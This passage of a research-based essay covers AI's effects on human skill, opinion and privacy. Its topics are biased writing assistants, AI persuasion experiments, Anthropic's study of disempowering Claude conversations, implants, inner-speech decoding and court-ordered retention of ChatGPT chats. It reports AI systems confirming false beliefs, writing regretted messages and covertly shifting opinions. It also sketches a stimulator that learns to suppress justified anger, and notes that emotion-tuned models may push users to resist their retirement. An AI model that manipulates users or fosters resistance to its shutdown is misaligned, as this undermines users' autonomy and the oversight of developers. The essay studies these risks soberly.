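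This doesn't refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. Their figures are also compatible with a real decline, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also may not have relied on AI enough to lose much skill, because it had not helped them find more growths. Another study they cite, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, but ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden a loss.

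Loss of skill matters for oversight because people can switch off an AI much more safely if they can still do its work. Regular practice without the AI is an obvious precaution, but the Polish doctors appeared to get worse even though they were already working without AI on some of their patients. If that result is right, occasional practice may not be enough.

### Proposed remedies

An international group that included doctors, ethicists and people with implants has tried to define what makers and researchers owe patients. In *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, Okun, Marjenin and colleagues found only seven relevant articles among 734. They define abandonment to include failing to obtain proper consent, failing to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support until the end of the device's stated lifetime, and failing to deal with immediate needs that could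 make the device unsafe or ineffective.

Okun and colleagues do not count the end of a failed trial as abandonment if researchers warned participants that it might end, told them when it did, and directed them to other accepted treatments. The last condition offers little to a patient like Leggett, who had already tried many drugs without success. Her trial ended because the company had no money, even though the device worked for her.

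A duty of support does little to protect patients if the company responsible for it no longer exists. Someone would have to set money aside before the first operation, or another organisation would have to agree in advance to take over the patients' care. Either would make trials more expensive and might prevent some from starting. Leggett might then never have had her three good years, which is a serious drawback of requiring this protection.

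A right to refuse removal would address a different problem. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, describe a gap in the rules on what sponsors and investigators owe patients after a trial, and examine Leggett's case under competing theories about whether a device can be part of someone's mind. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether a manufacturer should keep its property rights in a device that has become part of a person's body. If Leggett's implant was part of her in that sense, removing it was more like injuring her than taking back borrowed equipment.

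But an implant can stop working even if its user has a right to keep it. The Argus II users kept theirs, and some went blind again. Leggett's implant might also have become dangerous without support. A right to keep it would help her only if somebody had a duty to maintain it, or at least if she could get the software and technical documents another engineer would need.

Portable data could make it easier to leave a service. Wu cites research by Engels showing that people who cannot take their data with them become locked in and lose bargaining power when the service changes. A ChatGPT user could give old conversations to another model, which would then have a good deal of information about the user but still not respond as GPT-4o did. Brain recordings might carry over even less well, because a decoder trained on one set of electrodes may not work with another.

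Software engineers have a routine for withdrawing something that others rely on. They mark it as outdated, warn its users, explain what to use instead, and remove it only later. GPT-4o's users had about two weeks' notice, which was enough to copy out some conversations but probably not to rebuild a carefully tuned way of working. Longer notice would have helped them and cost OpenAI little more than running an old model for a few extra months. It would have helped Leggett much less, because there was nothing to switch to.

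Neither notice periods nor a right to keep using a model can be absolute, because developers sometimes need to withdraw a model quickly for safety. Users' attachment to the model may make that harder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. A rule could require several months' notice for ordinary retirements and allow immediate withdrawal in an emergency. Somebody outside the company would have to check that the emergency was real, since a developer that wanted to save money on an old model could otherwise call it unsafe.

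## Writing assistants that change their users' opinions

People notice when an implant or a chatbot disappears, but an assistant may change their opinions without their noticing. If so, they have no reason to object or to stop using it. Researchers first showed this with a fairly ordinary tool that suggests how to finish a sentence.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, the software secretly instructed the model to explain why social media was good, and for the other, why it was bad.

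Independent judges then classified the sentences. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explained some of the effect, because people who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant more closely. But the effect remained among people who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

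The assistants also shifted users' opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The effects were small in both directions, about 0.2 times the spread of individual answers. Few people noticed the bias. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of participants whose views the assistant supported and 30% of those whose views it contradicted.

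Jakesch and colleagues asked people only at the end what they had thought before the task. These recollections differed slightly depending on which assistant people had used, so someone whose opinion has shifted may misremember what they used to think.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others ran a larger follow-up with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

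About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. They were not a random group, but this probably makes the result more striking. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the biased assistant then moved towards the AI's, while those of unaided writers did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

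The researchers warned some participants about the bias in advance and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Nobody knows exactly why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or simply have the AI's arguments freshest in mind. Neither study tested whether the shift lasted. The researchers deliberately gave the assistants a strong bias, so the results show what such a tool could do, not what commercial ones are doing. A commercial model could easily have a weaker bias that nobody intended.

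### Open argument

A chatbot that argues openly can also change minds, and now does so better than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without knowing which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

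AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral chat. The table shows how human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (over the AI in the same experiment) |

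The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

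This complicates Musk's argument that people need more bandwidth to stay in control. An interface that let an AI send people more information per second might also make it more persuasive, since the only restriction that removed the AI's lead was a slower, narrower channel. The experiment tested only text, so it gives reason for caution about faster interfaces but doesn't show what effect they would have.

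AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked with the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of this influence faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on giving was detectable after about four and a half months.

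### What closer coupling adds

The shift of nearly half a point in the writing experiments would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, almost the same as the shift after open argument. The topics, questions and models differed, so the match means little. But a chatbot on a distant server can have a large effect after a quarter of an hour of use, without any close coupling.

Coupling may still matter in three ways, the first of which is the form of the influence. In the first experiment of the follow-up study, suggestions that appeared as people typed changed their opinions more than similar arguments in a list. This is the most direct evidence that working together with an AI adds to its influence, although a list is a much weaker comparison than a chatbot that answers objections.

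People may also find it harder to resist a writing assistant than a chatbot that argues with them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. It was less persuasive when people had read that its training data favoured the opposing party. Warnings failed in the writing experiments, perhaps because people are wary in an argument but not when they are completing their own sentence. But the warnings also differed, and hearing that an AI sides with one's political opponents is a better reason to resist it than hearing only that it is biased. Even for ordinary messages, a label saying only that they are AI-generated does little to make them less persuasive, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*.

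The third way is repetition, which may be the most important because the effect of a single conversation fades. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives the example of an AI that encourages someone to exercise. Such an AI never gets tired, can check in as often as works best, and can adjust its messages using what it has learned from other patients.

A rough calculation shows how much repetition could matter. Suppose an assistant shifts an opinion by *s* points a day, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives to the next day. The total then levels off at

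*s* / (1 − *r*).

If influence fades at a constant rate, a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months means that about 0.6% of what remains disappears each day. An assistant that moved its user's opinion by a tenth of a point a day, too little to notice, would eventually keep the opinion about 16 points from where it started.

The calculation assumes that small shifts add up, which nobody has shown for political opinions. The closest evidence concerns a much simpler judgment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and over 300 rounds their own judgments became more biased. But people rarely have strong convictions about such faces, and may resist more on questions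 they care about.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show what AI can do to people who agree to take part. To see what happens in ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

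They could not observe what users really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm:

- Reality distortion, for instance when Claude confirms a user's belief that intelligence agencies are stalking them.
- Value judgment distortion, when a user lets Claude decide who is right or whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, when Claude writes the messages or makes the decisions and the user carries them out.

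Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer but still occurred more than once in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The risk was also higher when users were strongly attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. This fits the worry about close coupling, but the pattern could also arise because people in trouble both rely on Claude more and are easier to mislead.

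Most users actively asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplied them. Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, and most of them continued to hold it. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

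In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for harm got a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers during training and found that it did not reliably discourage harmful ones. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

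All these rates depend on the judgment of AI models. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Small error rates also matter more when the events are rare. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 50 of the 76 severe cases it found per 100,000 conversations. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

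The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not measure what people did later or whether small influences accumulated. It would probably not detect a shift in someone's view of the death penalty that happened while an assistant completed their sentences. The figures are therefore poor evidence about the kind of influence found in the writing experiments.

### Changes under deep brain stimulation

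Writing assistants influence people through words, which people can at least read and reject, but write access to the brain can change how someone feels without using words. The longest-used form of write access is deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deliver current to structures deep in the brain.

In 2004, the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Stimulation let him move but made him manic, and drugs did not control the mania. Without stimulation he was clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while the device was off, and he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

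Mantione, Figee and Denys reported a milder change in 2014. A man who received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash, whose music had never particularly interested him. When the stimulator was off, he went back to his old favourites. He presumably experienced the change as an ordinary new taste in music.

Such cases don't show how common the changes are. Frederic Gilbert, who interviewed the epilepsy patient Rita Leggett, reviewed more than 1,500 articles with two colleagues in 2018. They found many claims that deep brain stimulation changes personality or autonomy but very few studies that had tested this on patients, and they suspected a speculative bubble. The cause of a change is also hard to identify. Parkinson's disease can itself affect mood and behaviour, doctors often change a patient's drugs after the operation, and someone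 who can suddenly move again may want a different life. Stimulation can clearly change moods and preferences in some people, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

### How a closed loop could steer someone by accident

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that a closed-loop device, which adjusts its stimulation to the brain activity it records, could influence people's choices without their noticing. The following account of how this might happen is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have connected a leading AI model to such a device. The AI company Nvidia and the implant maker Synchron came closer in 2025, when a paralysed man used an implant and AI to control his smart home, but that system did not act on his brain.

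Imagine a device for people with depression:

1. A decoder estimates the patient's mood from brain activity.
2. A program compares the estimate with a target that a doctor has set.
3. If the mood is too low, the program increases the stimulation.
4. It keeps a record of which adjustments worked, and repeats them earlier next time.

Suppose the patient's employer stops paying her for overtime. She gets angry, the decoder registers distress, and the device responds. She feels calmer and lets the matter drop. The program records a success and learns to respond at the first sign of anger. This makes her easier to exploit, though nobody intended it, and she would probably say she had got over it on her own.

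A little algebra shows why this doesn't require a malicious or even a very clever program. Let *d* be the amount by which an event would lower her mood without the device. Suppose the device increases stimulation by *k* units for every point her mood is below the target, and each unit raises her mood by *b* points. If her mood normally sits at the target, the drop that remains, *e*, satisfies

*e* = *d* − *bke*, so *e* = *d* / (1 + *bk*).

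If *bk* is 4, an event that would have lowered her mood by 5 points lowers it by only 1. The formula doesn't account for whether she had a good reason to be upset, so it reduces the symptoms of her illness and her anger at her employer by the same proportion.

A better decoder might tell illness from justified anger, and an advanced AI could use her messages and calendar to help. But someone would have to decide which feelings count as justified, and a more complicated system would be harder to check and have more ways to reach its target. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for speed or engagement might learn to nudge a user's moods or choices to improve its score.

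Today's devices, such as adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease, have much narrower targets, and medical staff set them up. The danger would grow if designers chose broader targets such as calm, focus or satisfaction.

### Safeguards against unnoticed influence

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose treating AI that interprets brain data as a fiduciary, someone who, like a doctor or lawyer, has a legal duty to act in another person's interest. They list three duties. Loyalty means not putting profit or a third party ahead of the user, and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care means competent design, testing and monitoring, and support for the user's own decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent.

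They would build these duties into the technology through a "guardian model". For instance, the brain often prepares a movement before the person is aware of intending it, so the guardian would let a robotic arm use this early signal to get ready, but not to move until the conscious intention followed. It would also regularly compare what the system had decoded with what the user then consciously did, and recalibrate the system if the two differed.

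A duty of loyalty would help against a company that sold influence over its users, but less against accidental steering, which involves no conflict of interest. The duty of care does cover accidents, but someone has to detect them first, and the guardian's comparison might miss them. If stimulation has already changed what the patient wants, her conscious actions will match the decoded signals and the comparison won't reveal the change. A better test would compare her decisions with goals she recorded before treatment, though a difference could also mean that she changed her mind for good reasons.

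Read-only devices would rule out steering by stimulation and the takeover through write access that niplav feared, but not influence through a screen. An assistant that could read a person's reaction to each suggestion and use it to choose the next one would also form a closed loop, acting through words instead of electrical stimulation. The writing experiments shifted opinions without any brain data. Limiting how much and how fast an assistant writes might do more to reduce this kind of influence, since such limits removed the AI's advantage over debaters.

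Independent audits look more promising because they don't depend on the user noticing anything. An auditor could randomly give some people the assistant and others a neutral version, and measure their opinions before and after. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, in standard deviations of individual answers, the test needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. That is 400 people per group for the effect of about 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found, and 40,000 for an effect a tenth as large. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run the larger test, but an outsider would need its cooperation.

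Implants would be harder to audit. Even if all of the roughly one hundred people who have received an implanted brain-computer interface took part, with 50 in each group, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.57 standard deviations or more. An audit also covers only the version tested, and a company can change the model on its servers the next day.

An off switch that users control protects them from influence they dislike, but they have little reason to use it against influence they don't notice. The higher ratings in Anthropic's data suggest that people may even enjoy some harmful conversations. A device that made its user more content could also weaken the wish to turn it off. Switching off an assistant does not restore its user's earlier opinions, at least not immediately.

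The switch would work better with a routine. The Dutch patient's doctors asked for his decision while the stimulator was off, and other users could review important decisions during planned breaks, perhaps with someone they trust. Such breaks are not always safe or comfortable, because symptoms can return quickly without stimulation. Writers can take a much easier precaution. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. He can also compare his later opinion with these notes, which are more reliable than his memory.

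## Decoded inner speech and stored chats

An assistant that knows a person well can help them more but can also influence them more easily. Integration may give an assistant access to words that people never say or type, while a remote centralised system collects what millions of people choose to send. In 2025, researchers reported decoding sentences that people had only imagined saying, and a court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted.

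### How a decoder picks up inner speech

Implants that restore speech normally require users to try to speak, even if nobody can understand the result. This is tiring, and people with partial paralysis often make distracting noises when they try. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether imagining the words would be enough. All four participants had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and one had had a stroke in the brainstem. One of the men with ALS could move only his eyes.

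The researchers began with seven short words, which participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read silently. For one woman with ALS, a program identified 72.6% of the words she imagined saying and 97.9% of those she tried to say aloud, compared with 14.3% expected from guessing. Her brain activity followed a similar pattern when she imagined a word as when she tried to say it, but was weaker. Electrodes implanted to decode attempted speech can therefore pick up inner speech too.

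Three participants then imagined whole sentences, which a decoder turned into text in real time. It estimated the sounds from brain activity, and a language model converted them into likely words. The team trained the decoder on up to an hour of imagined sentences, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, was 14%, 24% and 33% for the three participants. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates ranging from 26% to 54%.

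Even with a 26% chance of error per word, only about 5% of ten-word sentences would be entirely correct if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, so the real share may be higher. The participants still preferred imagining the words because it took less effort and looked more natural.

### Words nobody meant to send

In these tests, people imagined words on request. To see whether a decoder might also pick up private thoughts, Kunz and colleagues had the same woman memorise three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in those directions. Nobody told her how to remember them. A program could tell the arrows apart better than chance from activity in a speech area, presumably because she was repeating the directions in her head.

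Two comparisons support this explanation. The program failed when she had to remember only one arrow, which is easy without words, and when she memorised a drawing made of three lines. The signal was also stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows in words than when they asked her to picture them. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect.

In another task, two participants counted shapes of one colour on a crowded grid. A decoder limited to numbers tended to produce higher ones as the count went on. It estimated each number separately, so nothing in the program made the numbers rise.

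The team also asked participants to think about things like a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish. The researchers did not publish the output because they could not tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts.

The study therefore does not show that an implant can read arbitrary thoughts. The researchers did not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking, and much thought may not consist of words at all. All four participants had undergone brain surgery and cooperated over many sessions, so the method would not work on an unwilling stranger. The more immediate risk is that people who already use a speech implant might send something by accident.

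Later work suggests that some inner speech may be easier to detect. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) asked eight people in a brain scanner to repeat syllables silently, either softly or loudly. Speech motor areas were more active when the inner voice was louder. A passing thought might therefore be harder to decode than a deliberate inner sentence. But the experiment did not decode anything, and it used simple syllables, which are very different from someone's private worries.

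### Ignoring inner speech, or locking it with a password

Kunz and colleagues tried two protections, one of them for people who communicate by attempting to speak. Attempted and imagined words differ in a component of brain activity that reflects the intention to move, even in the man who could move only his eyes. The team trained a decoder on both kinds of speech and labelled every imagined sentence as silence. The decoder recognized attempted speech about as well as before and produced very little from inner speech. The team tested it only on recordings, not while someone was using it to communicate.

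For people who want to communicate by inner speech, the team instead added a password, a keyword the user must imagine before the system decodes anything. In 98.75% of live trials with one participant, again the woman who had memorised the arrows, the system correctly judged whether she had imagined the keyword. The 95% confidence interval runs from 93.2% to almost 100%, which is consistent with one mistake in 80 trials. If the system made this judgment 100 times a day, it would make about one mistake a day at the measured rate and about seven at the lower end of the interval. The overall accuracy does not distinguish missed keywords, which are only a nuisance, from false detections, which could send a private thought.

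Both protections limit the decoder's output, but the electrodes keep recording. Anyone with the recordings could run a different decoder on them without the password. A decoder the team had trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on inner speech. The researchers put the data behind their findings in a public archive, which lets others check their work. But any stored recording may reveal more as decoders improve, so people who agree to share one today cannot know exactly what they are sharing.

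### The order to keep deleted chats

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI on its articles without permission, and other publishers joined in. OpenAI normally erases a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days. According to *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*, the publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete the evidence.

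Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recalled that in January she had refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She had asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say it would do so voluntarily. On 13 May, she ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to erase or that privacy laws might require it to.

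OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers who built products on OpenAI's models. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu versions, as well as developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their requests or the answers. Employees of a large company could therefore still delete their chats, but someone who paid for ChatGPT at home could not. A few users tried to intervene, but the court turned them away because they were not parties to the case.

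OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the publishers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), it still had to retain the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep saving the output of certain accounts. In October, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could see the saved chats and that it was not giving them to anyone at that time.

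The order did not make anyone's chats public. OpenAI had also warned users that it might keep deleted chats if the law required it, so it did not exactly break its promise. But most people who delete a conversation probably don't expect a newspaper's lawsuit to preserve it.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read older chats, from December 2022 to November 2024. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), they first asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed searching the sample and handing over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

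The judges thought unrelated conversations could matter too, because they might show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but he thought the sample's small size, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting how the parties could use the logs protected it well enough. OpenAI had compared the case to one about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein pointed out that ChatGPT users had given the company their messages voluntarily.

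Removing names probably protects chats less than it protects most other records, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in chats. Lee similarly says that the protection depends on what the user revealed. Stein's distinction between chats and wiretaps is reasonable for a message that someone typed and sent, but it would be much harder to apply to a thought that a decoder sent by mistake.

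In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against copying books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accused of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the *Times* of trying to invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

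By October, OpenAI was using the 20 million chats in its defence. Its expert had found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in them, or about one per 830,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If that figure is right, almost none of the users whose chats the publishers received had been copying articles. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions.

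### Where each system processes its data

In the inner-speech study, a cable carried the signals from a connector on the participant's head to a dedicated computer. Three of the participants had 256 electrodes, each measured 30,000 times a second, or about 7.7 million measurements a second in total. The software reduced these to between 25,000 and 50,000 numbers a second, and the decoder reduced those to a few words at most. If the decoder runs on the user's own device, everything it leaves out can stay there, including inner speech the user never sent.

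| Design | What leaves the user's device | What a court could get from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder and language model on the device | Nothing | Nothing |
| Decoder on the device, remote language model | Decoded text | Any text the company stores |
| Remote decoder and language model | Brain recordings and text | Any recordings and text it stores |
| Ordinary chatbot | Typed text | Any text it stores |

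A local decoder protects the recordings, but once the decoded text reaches a remote model, the company can store it, search it or hand it to a court, much like any other chat. The text may also be a less accurate record of what the person meant than a typed chat. At the error rates in the study, a log could easily contain words that the user never imagined, with nothing to mark them as the decoder's mistakes.

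Data can be processed remotely without being stored remotely, as the zero data retention agreements show. Storing everything at home does not guarantee privacy, since a court can order someone to hand over their device. But the court would have to do this one person at a time, whereas a single order to OpenAI affected millions.

### Laws on neural data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, then bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored his recordings in its cloud. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it had anonymised the data it kept for research. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data anyway. The court gave anonymisation less weight than Stein did, although its case concerned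 a company's own research rather than evidence in a lawsuit.

The table compares the ruling with later measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Whether it binds | Inferences drawn from chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotiv ruling, Chile (2023) | Brain data from a consumer headset | Yes, but only the parties to the case | Not decided |
| Colorado's amendment to its privacy act (2024) | Neural data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone | Yes, and companies need consent | Not as neural data, though general rules cover inferences about health, for example |
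| California's amendment to its privacy act (in force since 2025) | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Yes, and people can limit some uses | Not as neural data, though personal profiles fall under the general law |
| UNESCO's recommendation (November 2025) | Neurotechnology, neural data and some other data that reveal mental states | No | Perhaps in principle, but chatbots are not its subject |
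| MIND Act, United States | A study of neural data and related data | Not law | The study could consider them |

California's definition of neural data expressly excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. If a headband detects anxiety by measuring someone's brain activity, the law treats the measurement as sensitive, but the same conclusion drawn from a month of chatbot messages is not neural data, even though the messages probably reveal far more than a headband can. Decoded speech is harder to classify because it begins as a measurement of the brain, but a company that receives only the text may have no way of knowing that.

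The MIND Act comes closer to dealing with this problem. It would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and related data that can reveal someone's mental state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act"* (2025). Three Democratic senators introduced it on 29 September 2025, and PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If passed, it would lead to a report within a year but would not immediately protect anyone's data.

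For now, general privacy law gives chatbot users more protection. Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken several requirements, including those on consent and transparency, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s OpenAI Findings*. Their investigation covered ChatGPT conversations and text OpenAI had collected from the web, but only for the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models.

Stronger laws would not necessarily have protected the deleted chats. Privacy laws usually allow companies to comply with court orders, and Wang's order applied even to chats that such laws might have required OpenAI to delete. A neural data law with the same exception for court orders would leave brain recordings on a company's servers just as exposed. Not storing the recordings would be much safer.

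### Reading chats to prevent harm

A company that stores nothing also has little chance of noticing someone planning violence. In June 2025, while OpenAI was under the order to keep deleted chats, it closed an account because of violent content. It did not tell the police, because it did not consider the risk imminent and credible. The user opened a second account, and on 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

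The province is now suing OpenAI for negligence. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations to go on the public record. The judge allowed OpenAI to hide instructions for making weapons, but rejected its arguments about privacy and the Canadian police investigation.

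British Columbia's privacy regulator is also investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour. OpenAI is challenging the regulator's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI is therefore under pressure to act on what its users write and to justify what it does with their information.

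The existing monitoring found the account, so more monitoring might not have prevented the attack. The problems were the decision about whom to tell and the second account. A lower threshold for calling the police might have helped, but it would also affect many harmless people. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people, or about 1,100 for every real attacker it caught. These numbers are invented, but any search for something this rare has the same problem. Someone has to read the flagged conversations before calling the police, and most will be from people who were writing a novel, venting or asking for help.

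A reasonable compromise is to let software check every conversation, let staff read only the flagged ones, and delete the rest quickly. This would protect most users from human readers, but a company that deletes chats after 30 days cannot notice a plan that develops over three months. Keeping chats longer would help it find such plans, but would also give courts, thieves and curious employees more to look at. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no company checks or stores their chats, so nobody can notice what they are planning.

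Companies that run brain interfaces should check only what a user has deliberately sent. Inner speech includes angry thoughts, remembered quotations and plans that people reject a moment later, and a decoder that gets a quarter of the words wrong would be too unreliable to base a police report on. The imagined password makes it clear when a user means to send something. The headband Bashkansky imagines would send its user's thoughts to an AI every ten seconds, whether or not the user meant to send them. The company's classifiers would then check passing thoughts along with real requests, and a court could order the company to keep them all.
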